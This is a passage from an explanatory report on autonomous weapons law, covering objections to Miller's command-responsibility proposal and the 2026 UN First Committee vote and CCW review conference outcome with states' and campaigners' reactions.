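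Courts treat a lack of effective control as a defence to command responsibility, so a state could shield its officers by giving them weapons they cannot control. Miller's proposal addresses this by making control a condition of using the weapon, so a lack of control becomes a reason not to field it.

There are several objections:

- **It allows too little control.** Human Rights Watch would reject it because the commander might never see the target. Miller accepts this, and thinks that using an exceptionally reliable autonomous weapon could even be a way of taking precautions. His minimum does not include a means of stopping a weapon once it is in use, so it would permit a drone that nobody can recall, provided the commander had limited where and when it flies.
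- **It assumes that command responsibility applies to weapons.** Spadaro denies this, and under current law she is probably right. The duties that Miller relies on survive her objection, because commanders must take precautions and supervise their human subordinates anyway. His claim that a commander "could be criminally liable" for not investigating is more doubtful, since superior responsibility still requires somebody to have committed a crime.
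- **It treats the first failure as a clearer turning point than it is.** Miller writes that an autonomous weapon's unintended action is truly unforeseeable only the first time. But the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 had different technical causes, so the first put commanders on notice of the danger without telling them how the second would happen.
- **It may be impractical for the most complex software.** Miller admits that people often cannot reconstruct why AI did something, and he considers "understandable AI" essential for lawful use. The version that states adopted in September no longer mentions explainability.

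The United States might find Miller's reading easier to accept than the campaigners', because his allows autonomous attacks and rests on the existing law of command. But five years after he published it, American delegates were still rejecting the term "human control".

### The October vote and the November conference

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for states to negotiate an instrument. According to the ICRC, 163 states supported the call, more than are party to the CCW. The General Assembly can vote by majority, so no single state could block the resolution, but the resolution does not oblige any state to negotiate.

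The CCW's review conference, held every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The talks ran past their deadline of Friday 20 November into early Saturday.

States agreed on a weaker mandate, which gives a group of experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and make recommendations on its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The conference president said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the law of war and which they can regulate.

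Russia and the United States both opposed binding rules, but Russia appears to have resisted more. Advocacy groups blamed that week's obstruction largely on Russia, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, summarises a Guardian report that Russia had dragged out the talks, while more than 100 states wanted a treaty. These accounts come mainly from campaigners and the press, and Russia had promised in September to work constructively towards a new mandate. It had also said then that the expert group should remain "a forum for discussions", and the outcome was close to that. The United States seems to have had more influence on the experts' report in September, when Human Rights Watch named both countries among those that weakened it.

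Officials viewed the result more favorably than campaigners did. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement by the end of 2026. She told reporters that the way to one was "still open", according to A News. The ICRC regretted that states had missed an opportunity and again asked them to ban unpredictable weapons and those that target people. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch objected that it did not set out the steps needed to adopt new rules. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

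Commanders will have to work from existing law until at least 2028. If the experts cannot agree by then, the states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, where they would not need Russia's consent. States did this with landmines in 1997, after the CCW's rules on mines disappointed them. But the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have stayed out of the resulting Mine Ban Treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way would probably not bind their commanders either.
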